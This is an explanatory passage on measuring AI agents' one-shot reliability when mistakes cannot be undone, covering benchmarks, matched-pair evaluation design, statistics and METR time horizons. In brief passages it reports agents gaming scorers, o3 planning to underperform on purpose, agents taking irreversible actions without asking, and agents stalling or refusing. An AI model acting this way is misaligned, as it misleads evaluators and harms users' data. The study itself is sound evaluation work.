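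*Lost in the Grid* (2026) uses this property to show how a plan fails. The model writes out a whole solution, a program plays it, and a solver checks after every push whether the puzzle can still be solved. This distinguishes a plan that created a dead end from one that ran out of moves or never moved a box. In a second version, the model sees the board again after every one to three moves, but it cannot undo a push, and the run still ends at the first proven dead end.

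Not every Sokoban test measures whether a model can avoid mistakes that cannot be undone. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and two other reasoning models on straight corridors with one box. Performance declined once a solution needed more than about 25 moves. The player starts at one end, the goal is at the other and the box is between them, so the player can only push the box towards the goal and there are no dead ends to avoid. The models probably failed because they miscounted the squares, which is an error of execution rather than a lack of foresight.

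NetHack, a dungeon game, is a much longer test. A game can take more than 10,000 actions, and death ends it permanently. The BALROG benchmark takes the deepest level and the highest experience an agent reaches and converts them into the chance that a human player at that point would go on to win. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on BALROG's public leaderboard was 20.6%, from GPT-6 Astra's best of five games. The paper's own agent, which was based on GPT-5.6 and could search a full record of its play, reached 25.7% in its best first game.

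The agents did better when they could learn from earlier deaths. Fox and colleagues let each agent play five games in a row from the same random seed. With GPT-5.6, the best of the five games averaged 24.5% when the agent kept its record from game to game and 13.5% when it had no record. In the first game, before there were any deaths to learn from, the record made only a modest difference.

Death is permanent for the character in this experiment, but the agent gets another game. Only the average score in the first game comes close to measuring one-shot success, and it is still imperfect because an agent that rushes to a deep level and dies there keeps the points for reaching it.

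Some benchmarks include ordinary work tasks in which a mistake can be permanent. *AgentRewind* introduced MettleBench, which has 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 requirements each. In one, an agent has to remove leaked passwords from a project's history and recover work that colleagues lost when someone deleted their branches. The lost work survives only in old commits that no branch points to. If the agent removes the passwords first, it permanently destroys those commits.

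Without a rewind function, agents solved between 28.0% (Kimi K2.5) and 73.2% (Qwen3.7-Max) of the MettleBench tasks, with GPT-5.4 at 62.2%. These scores include retries. After each submission, the agent was told the first requirement it had failed, and it could keep trying until it failed the same requirement five times in a row. Agents could correct many mistakes this way, but they could not undo deleting a commit.

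*OSWORLD 2.0* covers office and professional computer work, and its typical task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. The agents spent less than 7% of their activity on recovering from or repairing mistakes. In one task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new purchases. Most failures had other causes, such as missed messages and forgotten instructions, so the completion rate is a poor measure of how often agents did permanent damage.

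Agents can also make a permanent mistake by acting before they know enough. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) asked agents to cancel a record when more than one matched the request but the tool returned only part of the results. In one version of the test, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in its final message in 63% of the runs in which it went ahead. By then the cancellation could not be reversed, though the agent could easily have asked the user first.

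### The same task with and without undo

Comparing scores across different benchmarks cannot show how much an agent depends on undoing its mistakes. An agent may do worse in NetHack than in a coding test because death is permanent, or because the game is harder in other ways. A matched-pair test avoids this problem because it gives the agent the same task twice, once with a way to undo mistakes and once without.

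The tester can build it in four steps:

1. Choose a task with an avoidable dead end. The agent should be able to reach the goal safely, but some plausible action should make the goal unreachable.
2. Make two versions from the same starting state. In one, the agent can restore an earlier state. In the other, it cannot. The instructions, permission to inspect the system, room for rehearsal, time limit and verifier stay the same.
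3. Tell the agent in each version whether it can restore anything.
4. Run both versions many times. Between runs, the tester restores the environment from a copy that the agent cannot reach.

The success rate without undo is the one-shot success rate, provided the agent also cannot repeat a consequential action. The difference between the success rates with and without undo measures how much the agent gains from undoing its mistakes. In the migration example, the difference would be zero for agent A and 100 points for agent B, or less if B read the draft more carefully after learning there was no snapshot.

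For the first step, MettleBench offers a useful precaution. Each task comes with a script that completes it without going back and another that does the same work in the wrong order. The first script must pass, which shows that a safe route exists, and the second must fail, which shows that the order matters.

The undo function needs checking too. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) argues that, besides an undo command, the agent needs a copy of the earlier state, permission to restore it and a tested recovery procedure. Restoring the old state must not destroy later work, and the action must not have had permanent effects elsewhere. If any of these conditions fails, both versions of the task may contain the same dead end, and the comparison will make the agent look less dependent on undo than it is.

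*AgentRewind* comes close to such a test. GPT-5.4 solved 87.8% of the MettleBench tasks when it could return to an earlier checkpoint and 62.2% when it could only continue from its current state. The tasks and tools were otherwise the same. But rewinding also removed failed steps from the model's context and added a summary of what had gone wrong, so the 25.6-point difference is not due only to undoing actions.

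Another version of the agent kept the rewound context and the summary but left the files as they were. It solved only 43.9% of the tasks, fewer than the agent that never rewound anything. Comparing this version with the one that also restored the files probably exaggerates the value of undo, even though only the file restoration differs, because the model's restored context described files that no longer existed in that form. A fair version without undo has to give the agent accurate information about the current state.

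The experiment also shows why a full restart is a poor substitute for undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the agent solved 83.1% of tasks with rewind, 78.7% when it simply continued, and 70.8% when each failed submission sent it back to the beginning with notes on its earlier attempts. A restart removes the agent's correct work along with the damage. In one MettleBench task, a smaller model restarted 26 times and never completed the task, because each restart recovered the files it had damaged but discarded the repairs it had finished.

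*UndoBench* (2026) inserts exactly one fault into each run, such as a lost confirmation that makes a successful action look like a failure. Every agent then faces a similar problem, and the benchmark measures how well it recovers. In a matched-pair test, by contrast, the only mistakes are the agent's own, so an agent that avoids them keeps its score when the undo function is removed.

Some existing tests would be easy to adapt. Fox and colleagues note that some ARC-AGI-3 games have an undo action. A tester could switch it off, but would also have to stop the agent from restarting levels.

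The hazard-free control used by Chowdhury and colleagues would be a useful third version. An agent that fails without undo may have overlooked the danger, or it may lack another skill the task requires. If it also fails when the dangerous action does no harm, the dead end is probably not its main problem.

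## A worked evaluation, from design to report

A tester can extend a matched-pair test with a third version of each task, in which the agent commits to its whole plan before acting. The test then also measures how much the agent gains from seeing the results of its actions. The evaluation below uses all three versions. Its tasks, settings and results are invented.

A company wants to know whether an agent can change its live databases without a person approving each command. The tester therefore needs the agent's one-shot success rate on this kind of work.

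### Deciding which actions count

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they choose any tests. The guide mainly covers simpler tests, but many of its practices also apply to agents. A tester measuring one-shot success has to start by listing the consequential actions.

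*Can You Undo It?* offers a scale for this, from R0 to R4. R0 commands only read data. An agent can reverse an R1 action exactly, while an R2 action leaves a limited difference that the person in charge has accepted. R3 typically covers destructive commands inside a closed system. R4 includes anything that sends content to outsiders and any unclassified command. In this evaluation, the tester counts everything from R2 up as consequential.

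A command's name is not enough to classify it. A database query that begins with `SELECT` usually only reads, but it can call a function that changes data. Dropping a table the agent has just created undoes the creation, but it also deletes any rows a colleague has added since. People disagree about such cases. *Can You Undo It?* reports that when a coauthor reviewed 148 of the draft labels with an AI's help, the reviewer agreed with the draft in only 75 cases and assigned a higher class in 67. Two people should label the commands separately and settle their differences before the first run, so that nobody can reclassify an action after seeing which agent its label hurts.

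### Choosing the tasks and fixing the budget

The tester writes 200 tasks, each with a safe route to the goal and a plausible mistake that makes the goal unreachable. The tester chooses this number using a power analysis, which estimates how large a difference the test could detect. If the result changes between two conditions on about a quarter of the tasks, 200 tasks give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points. With 50 tasks, the difference would have to be about 20 points for the same chance of detection.

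The tester also writes 30 practice tasks, uses them to adjust the prompt, the scaffold and the limits, and then freezes all three. *UndoBench* similarly uses 24 of its 36 workflows for development and validation and the other 12 for the main study.

Each run is limited to 60 turns and 200,000 tokens, and the agent submits its work once. These limits should be high enough that few practice runs reach them. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn that small gains in efficiency can produce large differences in accuracy when a timeout cuts runs short. A tight limit would also favor whichever condition needs the fewest turns.

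The agent may read the database and the code freely, but it gets no copy to rehearse on in any condition. With a copy, it could debug its "fixed" plan by trial and error before submitting it. The results therefore apply to jobs where rehearsal is impossible, and the agent might do better where the company can provide a copy.

### Three conditions and what they compare

| Condition | What the agent can do | Tasks solved (invented) |
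|---|---|---|
| Feedback and undo | See the result of each command, restore a snapshot and try again | 156 of 200 (78%) |
| Feedback without undo | See the result of each command, but neither undo nor repeat a consequential action | 122 of 200 (61%) |
| Plan fixed in advance | Read first, then submit a complete list of commands, which the tester executes | 80 of 200 (40%) |

The tester tells the agent which condition applies, starts every run from the same saved state, and mixes the conditions in random order. If all the runs with undo came first, a change to the model or a slow server in the second week would look like an effect of removing undo.

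The one-shot success rate is 61%. The 17-point difference between the first two conditions estimates how much the agent gains on these tasks from undoing an action and trying again. It doesn't measure how skilled the agent is at recovery, because an agent that rarely makes mistakes has little to recover from. The company may not see the same difference in its own work, where dead ends may be less common than in tasks written to contain them.

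The 21-point difference between the second and third conditions estimates the value of seeing results while acting. Some of that value comes from correcting harmless errors, such as a misspelled command, and some from facts the agent could not have learned by reading, such as how the live system responds to a lock on a table. The difference is therefore not a measure of poor planning. The 40% isn't a pure measure of planning either, since one typing error can ruin a sound plan.

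### The margin of error on 17 points

Because every task appears in every condition, the tester can compare results task by task:

| | Solved without undo | Failed without undo |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with undo | 114 | 42 |
| Failed with undo | 8 | 36 |

On 150 tasks the result was the same either way, so the difference of (42 − 8) / 200, or 17 percentage points, comes entirely from the other 50.

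*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error for such a comparison. The tester scores each task +1 if the agent solved it only with undo, −1 if only without, and 0 otherwise. The variance of these 200 scores is 0.222, so the standard error is √(0.222 / 200), or 3.3 points. The margin for a 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors, or about 6.5 points, so the gain from undo probably lies between 10.5 and 23.5 points. Treating the two conditions as unrelated samples would give a margin of 8.9 points. Pairing narrows the interval because tasks that are hard in one condition tend to be hard in the other.

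McNemar's test, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) applies to paired results, checks whether a split as uneven as 42 to 8 could be due to chance. Its statistic is (|42 − 8| − 1)² / (42 + 8) = 21.8, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

Having a snapshot should rarely make a task harder, so most of the eight tasks solved only without undo probably reflect run-to-run variation. Some of the 42 must too, so the tester can't present them as a list of tasks that require undo.

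The margin of error for the 21-point difference could be anywhere from 5.7 to 13.5 points, depending on how many tasks were solved in both conditions. The totals alone do not show this overlap, so a report should include the paired counts for each comparison. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a single test for three or more sets of results on the same tasks. With only two sets, the test gives the same answer as Miller's method.

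### Why more runs are not more tasks

The tester could reduce the effect of luck by running each task 20 times in each condition. That would produce 4,000 results per condition, but from only 200 tasks. If one migration is easy for the agent, 20 successes on it are weak evidence of how the agent will do on the next one.

In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, published in November 2026, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) separate the two sources of uncertainty. For M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average success rate is:

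(τ² + q / N) / M

τ² is the variance of the agent's true success rate across tasks, and q is the average variance in a single run's outcome due to luck. Extra runs shrink only the second term, while extra tasks shrink both. The formula assumes the tasks are independent draws from the kind of work the tester cares about.

In their simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the average success rate was 48.3% and the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave an incorrect standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

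The same formula works for the difference between two conditions, with τ² as the variation in the true gain from undo. Suppose that of the 0.222 variance in the example, 0.10 comes from differences between tasks and the rest from luck. The tester then has these options:

| Design | Total runs in the two conditions | Margin on the gain from undo |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, 1 run per condition | 400 | ±6.5 points |
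| 200 tasks, 5 runs per condition | 2,000 | ±4.9 points |
| 200 tasks, 20 runs per condition | 8,000 | ±4.5 points |
| 400 tasks, 1 run per condition | 800 | ±4.6 points |

Doubling the number of tasks helps almost as much as running each original task 20 times, and it takes a tenth as many runs. But writing 200 more good tasks may cost more than running the agent, and only repeated runs show how reliable the agent is on a particular task.

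The right margin also depends on which tasks the result should cover. *New Report*, on statistical models for evaluation, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's tasks from accuracy on the wider range of similar tasks. With 20 runs per condition, the margin for these exact 200 tasks would be only 1.1 points. The company needs the wider margin because it will give the agent new tasks, but a developer comparing two versions of an agent on a fixed benchmark may want the narrower one. For SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36.

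Tasks can also be related to each other. If the tester wrote ten tasks for each of 20 databases, one confusing database might affect all ten of its tasks. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. In the example, a correlation of 0.3 between the gains within each database would widen the margin from 6.5 to about 12.6 points.

*UndoBench* compared plain retries with retries that carried an identifying key, which lets a server recognize a repeated request. The recovery rate was 10.7 points higher with the keys, across 960 paired trials per method. But the trials came from only 12 tasks, and the 95% interval ran from 0 to 24.2 points. Typical evaluations of language models understate their uncertainty, reporting standard errors 40% to 60% too small, according to a finding by Messing cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition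 Drift in Language Models* (2026).

### The cost of claiming 99% reliability

Rabanser and colleagues point out that engineers in safety-critical fields set target probabilities for catastrophic failure. Suppose the company will accept a failure rate of at most 1%, and a later version of the agent completes 300 independent tasks without a failure.

The true failure rate could still be close to 1%. An agent that fails each task with probability f has a (1 − f)^300 chance of completing all 300 tasks. That chance falls to 5% when f is 0.99%, so the 95% upper confidence bound is 0.99%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 2,995 tasks without a failure.

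One failure raises the number of tasks needed for the 1% bound from about 300 to 473. An agent that fails one task in 200 on average is well within the company's limit, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure.

Running one task 300 times would bound the failure rate only for that task. Milletarì and Kundu also warn that when every run succeeds, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the agent may still fail sometimes. After 20 successes in 20 runs of a task, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate for that task is still 13.9%.

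Faulty tasks can easily outweigh all this. If 2% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect agent will appear to fail about six of the 300 tasks. If the verifier misses half of all real failures, zero recorded failures support an upper bound of only 2% on the failure rate, not 1%. Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in τ-bench's airline tasks had made leading agents' pass^5 almost 50% too low. More runs do not fix these faults, so a tester who wants to certify high reliability should first have people check every task and a sample of the verifier's decisions. Estimates of the time horizon at 99% success have the same problem.

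### Leaked and practiced tasks

An agent may already know a test's answers or look them up. NIST found that GPT-5 solved three of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a hacking test, by looking up answers or walkthroughs online, and that o3 solved one this way. Blocking internet access prevents lookups, but it doesn't remove what a model memorized in training.

Practice is harder to detect than a leaked answer. During reinforcement learning, a model can attempt similar tasks thousands of times, with a reset after each failure. In effect, it retries before the test and then succeeds on the first run. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after such training on the Thinkingbox customer-service tasks. Its single-run success rate rose by 3.9 to 14.5 points across the five companies, but its pass@5 and pass@20 did not change significantly. As in the study by Yue and colleagues, the training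 seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve.

That improvement is useful if the company's future tasks resemble the ones the model practiced. To find out how far it extends, the tester can write new tasks after the model's release and change some familiar tasks so that the practiced answer destroys data. A much lower score on either kind suggests that the original score depended on memory or habit.

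### A scorer that reveals answers

Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents edited the scoring code, found later versions of the code in a project's history, or returned fixed answers that happened to pass the tests. In the example, an agent would usually find such a leak by running commands. The leak would therefore raise the two scores with feedback but not the score for fixed plans, and the tester would mistake its effect for a benefit of feedback.

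It is safest to keep the scorer where the agent cannot reach it. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of industrial data analysis, kept the scorer in a separate container that the agent could not access during a run. NIST also recommends extra checks that the agent does not know about. A solution that passes the visible checks but fails the hidden ones is worth inspecting.

The transcripts can show how an agent succeeded, which the scores do not. NIST gave several AI models the transcripts and each task's intended solution, and asked them to flag successful runs that took another route. People then checked the flagged runs, since an unexpected route may be legitimate.

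### Agents that recognize a simulation

If an agent works out that the database is a test copy, it may take risks that it would avoid in real use, because no real customer will lose anything. It may also be unusually careful because it expects to be graded. Its score without undo could therefore be too high or too low.

Sometimes the transcript shows this directly. Kirgis and colleagues quote OpenAI's o3 planning to answer physics questions incorrectly because it expected a penalty for doing too well. But a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so counting such remarks gives only a minimum. The tester can learn more by making some copies more realistic, with months of plausible logs and other users at work, and checking whether the agent behaves differently on the same tasks.

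### Refusing and stalling

An agent that learns its next command is final may refuse to run it, or keep checking until it runs out of turns. The verifier counts both outcomes as failures, just as it counts a deleted table as a failure.

The tester should therefore record how each run failed. In the example, the agent failed 44 tasks with undo and 78 without it. Suppose it stopped before acting in 4 of the 44 and 30 of the 78. Those 26 extra stops would account for most of the 34 extra failures, and the 17-point difference would reflect caution more than mistakes the agent couldn't undo.

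Some of that caution might be justified. Peng and colleagues built pairs of decisions that differ only in the data, so that the agent should continue in one case and stop or change course in the other. Across 13 models, agents chose correctly in 92% of the cases where they should have continued, but in only 19% of the others. When the researchers told the agents explicitly that they could stop, the highest-scoring agent's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% where continuing was wrong, and fell from 82% to 67% where it was right.

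A warning that an action is final could have the same mixed effect. The tester can check by adding tasks in which the right decision is to leave the database alone, and scoring them separately. Needless questions are also worth counting, because *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* reports that some agents ask the user for clarification even when the available records contain the answer.

### Removing information along with undo

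A snapshot also gives the agent information. The agent can restore it to see what a column contained before a change, or compare it with the current data to see what a command did. If the tester deletes the snapshot, the agent loses this information as well as its ability to undo.

The lost confirmations in *UndoBench* caused a similar problem. The agents in its main study, based on two small Llama models, completed 83.5% of runs under normal conditions. When the confirmation went missing, they succeeded in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. With plain retries, 53.3% of all trials produced a duplicate effect, such as a second payment. The database migration task produced no duplicates because the database rejected the second attempt. The agents may have correctly predicted the effect of each command without knowing whether it had happened.

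To keep the comparison fair, the tester should give the agent a read-only copy of the original data in both conditions, along with the same logs and confirmations. If adding the copy raises the score in the condition without undo, part of the original 17-point difference came from missing information.

### Reporting the result

In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for AI evaluation as only beginning to emerge. Readers often cannot tell how a test was run. NIST had allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified while other evaluators had blocked it, and it discovered this difference only by reading their transcripts.

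If the tester dropped ten failed runs from the condition without undo and blamed the network, that condition's success rate would rise from 61% to 64.2%. Before the test, the tester should write down which faults justify discarding a run, then apply that rule to successes as well as failures. For paired comparisons, the simplest remedy for a discarded run is to repeat the task in every condition.

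The report on the invented evaluation would give the three success rates, the paired counts, the margins and the reasons for failure, together with these details:

| Item | Disclosure in the example |
|---|---|
| Runs | One per task in each condition, 600 in total |
| Turns | At most 60 per run, including reading |
| Tokens | At most 200,000 per run, including private reasoning |
| Executions | Tests allowed within the turn limit in the feedback conditions; none before submission for fixed plans |
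| Submissions | One per run, with no message from the verifier |
| Resets | By the tester between runs, with no memory carried over |
| Undo | Database snapshot in the first condition only; the agent knew whether it had one |
| Selection among outputs | None; the verifier scored the only submission |
| Discarded runs | Nine, from three tasks hit by a server failure; the tester repeated all three tasks in every condition |

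## What a time horizon counts as success

Time horizons are among the best-known measures of AI agents, and they express ability in hours instead of percentages. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced them in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). The paper defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

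The hours describe how hard a task is for people, not how long the agent works on it. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent can make many mistakes and still succeed if it corrects them before the run ends, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can get through ten hours' worth of steps without a mistake.

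### From timed tasks to a curve

The original study used 170 tasks, and METR later expanded the set to 228. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. METR turns the results on such tasks into a horizon in five steps:

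1. Skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where there are no usable times, an expert's estimate takes their place.
2. The agent attempts each task in several independent runs. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR's current procedure uses six.
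3. A scoring program marks each run as a success or a failure. Some tasks produce a score on a scale, so METR sets a threshold. For RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research tasks, the threshold is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the agent's success rate from the length of a task.
5. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

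For a task of length t, the curve is:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, because a task of length h gives a success rate of 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. The number β determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Setting the success rate to p and solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

horizon at p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon, for example, is h(1/4)^(1/β). METR fits h and β separately for each model. Some tasks are variations on one another, so METR gives each task less weight the more variants it has.

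### Retries between runs and within them

If an agent succeeds in four of eight runs of a task, METR uses a success rate of 50% for that task, whereas pass@8 would count it as solved. The time horizon therefore expresses pass@1 in hours. Extra runs make the estimate more precise but do not raise it on average.

Within a run, the agent can test and revise its work up to a token and time limit. METR checks afterwards that the token budget was large enough. It also searches the transcripts for "reward hacks", in which an agent exploits the scoring program without doing the task, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. An agent that succeeds after twelve failed attempts at the same function keeps its score, because retrying is a legitimate way to finish the task.

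Trial and error is part of what METR wants to measure. METR describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. An agent that could not react to what it found would fail many such tasks, however well it planned. Kwa and colleagues also say that one of the main reasons horizons have grown is that agents adapt better to their mistakes.

The people whose times set the task lengths generally received the same instructions and tools as the agents, so their times also include failed tests and corrections. This makes the comparison between people and agents fairer, but it does not separate planning from retrying for either group.

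Agents can sometimes succeed without retries. METR says that agents are faster than people partly because they can often write code in one go. That fits the experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which two commercial coding agents did almost as well without running any tests. But the tasks in that experiment were ordinary bug fixes, and the result may not hold for tasks that take a person ten hours. Measuring the time horizon with and without test runs would show how much agents gain from feedback on longer tasks.

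Some evidence suggests that a lack of feedback makes long tasks harder. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that agents struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback or where they had to seek out information themselves. They also rated the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as limited resources, novel situations and changing environments. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. This result uses a combined score, so it does not isolate the effect of mistakes that an agent cannot undo. The transcripts came from GPT-4 and o1, which are far weaker than current models.

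The scoring program also limits what counts as a success. It checks the result, like the verifier in the migration example, and METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria. METR later found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. Its newest task suite includes some tasks that only people can score. In one, according to Faisal, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough.

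### Task lengths from people who succeeded

METR counts an agent's failed attempts against its success rate, but it leaves out people's failed attempts when it calculates a task's length, averaging only the successful times. On tasks that take longer than a minute, only 286 of 558 human attempts (51%) succeeded.

Suppose four people attempt a task. Two finish it, one in two hours and the other in four, and the other two give up after eight. METR's method assigns the task a length of 2.8 hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times. But if the people who gave up would have needed more than eight hours, the median time for all four is more than four hours, so 2.8 hours is too short to represent the whole group.

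METR left failed attempts out of its measured task lengths because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. For example, someone might stop after an hour because of another appointment, which doesn't show that the task takes more than an hour. METR acknowledges that treating a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that the task takes longer than X hours would increase the measured lengths.

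*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), an independent reanalysis, estimated that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A ten-hour horizon would become 12.8 to 14.7 hours, although the agent would have solved the same tasks. The calculation changes only the task lengths, so it provides no new information about the agent's ability to plan or retry.

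The people METR hired succeeded about half the time on this mix of longer tasks, so an agent that fails half its runs at its horizon is not necessarily less reliable than they were. The two figures are hard to compare directly, though, because the human figure covers tasks of many lengths and includes people who stopped for unrelated reasons.

Correcting other errors in the task lengths can lower the horizon. In a March 2026 analysis, METR estimated that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are likely to be the ones METR overestimated most, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. One rough correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but it is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out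 a reduction of anywhere from nothing to 60%.

Estimated human times matter more as tasks get longer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks use an expert's estimate because METR had no valid human times. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, presents METR's newest evaluations. The new suite has longer tasks, and most of their human times are estimates, according to Faisal. The question of whether to include failed human attempts hardly arises for such tasks, because few attempts were measured.

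A person's background makes an even larger difference. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a task that takes a skilled newcomer ten hours would take a maintainer about half an hour to two hours. METR recommends reading the horizon as the working time of a new hire or freelance contractor. A company that compared its own staff's working time with a published horizon would expect too much of the agent.

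### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

Someone who cannot undo a mistake usually needs a success rate well above 50%. Kwa and colleagues also published 80% horizons, which were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours. From the formula for the 80% horizon, (1/4)^(1/β) must equal 1/5, so β is about 0.86. The 99% horizon is then 10 × (1/99)^(1/0.86) hours, which means the curve predicts 99% success only on tasks that take a person just under three minutes or less.

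The prediction depends heavily on the shape of the curve. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. The success rate on a task of length t is then 0.5^(t / h), where h is the 50% time horizon. With a ten-hour horizon, the success rate is 50% at ten hours, 25% at 20 hours and 12.5% at 30 hours. The addition test by Sinha and colleagues uses the same mathematics, with steps in place of minutes. The failure rate includes only mistakes that the agent does not repair, so a low rate could come from good planning or good recovery.

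With a constant failure rate and a 50% horizon of ten hours, the 99% horizon is close to nine minutes, three times the logistic prediction. A third option is the Weibull curve from survival statistics, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall during a task. It can match both the 50% and the 80% horizon, and puts the 99% horizon at about a minute and a half.

| Success rate | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve |
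|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours | 3.2 hours | 2 hours |
| 90% | 47 minutes | 91 minutes | 41 minutes |
| 99% | 2.9 minutes | 8.7 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

The three curves agree at 50% success, where METR has the most useful data, but differ by a factor of six at 99%. The choice of curve therefore matters most to people who need the highest reliability.

### Why METR doesn't report a 99% horizon

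METR publishes no 99% horizons because its tasks cannot be used to measure them. METR estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, but its whole suite has only 228. An agent would similarly have to complete about 300 tasks without failing any to show that its failure rate is at most 1%. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and human times harder to measure reliably.

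Measuring a 99% horizon would require that almost none of those tasks be broken. If 2% were broken, METR would have to put every model's 99% horizon at zero, though the 50% horizons would barely change.

Even the 80% horizon is not fully reliable. The logistic curve has only two adjustable parameters, so METR cannot fit its top and bottom separately. An improvement on very hard tasks can therefore flatten the curve and reduce the 80% horizon, even if the model does no worse on any task.

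Models also fail very easy tasks more often than the curve predicts. METR tested how much this matters by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Even though this only improved the results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The real failures on easy tasks had made the curve slope more gently, which raised the predicted success rate on very long tasks and lowered it on moderately long ones.

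One of METR's alternative curves allows for such failures by multiplying every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even a trivial task fails once in 200 runs. In the ten-hour example, this would cut the 99% horizon from 2.9 minutes to about 1.3. If trivial tasks failed once in 100 runs, there would be no 99% horizon. METR based the 0.995 loosely on research into human error, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts.

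Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They found that difficulty hardly increased between about 2 and 30 minutes. This is another problem for the 99% horizon because two of the three predictions for it fall in that range, where a task's human time barely helps predict whether an agent will fail.

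A user who needs 99% reliability therefore can't get a safe task length by converting the published horizon to a 99% horizon. Even if the conversion were accurate, the result would be an average over METR's tasks, based on runs in which the agent could correct its own mistakes.

### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts that any AI model's 80% horizon will be 3.1 times shorter than its 50% horizon. But Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of four to six, and METR's figures for Opus 4.6 in March 2026 imply about ten.

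Part of the discrepancy comes from the method. METR's logistic curve was probably too shallow for Opus 4.6, and errors in the task lengths flatten it further. After METR's rough correction for those errors, several curves gave ratios between five and six. The Weibull curve is the most direct test because it includes a constant failure rate as a special case, so the fit could have produced one. It put the 50% horizon at 6 hours 49 minutes and the 80% horizon at 1 hour 14 minutes, a ratio of 5.5.

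A ratio above 3.1 means that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. An agent that gets through the first hour is then less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first, possibly because it has already understood the problem and found its main obstacles.

But the same pattern can appear even if no agent becomes less likely to fail as it goes on. Suppose half of the tasks of every length are easy for an agent and half are hard, and the agent fails at a constant rate on each kind. At short lengths, most failures occur on the hard tasks. At longer lengths, the agent already fails almost all the hard tasks, so most of the further drop in success comes from the easy ones, where the failure rate is low. The average failure rate therefore falls even though neither rate changes. METR's data are thus evidence against a single constant failure rate for all tasks, but not against a constant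 rate within each task.

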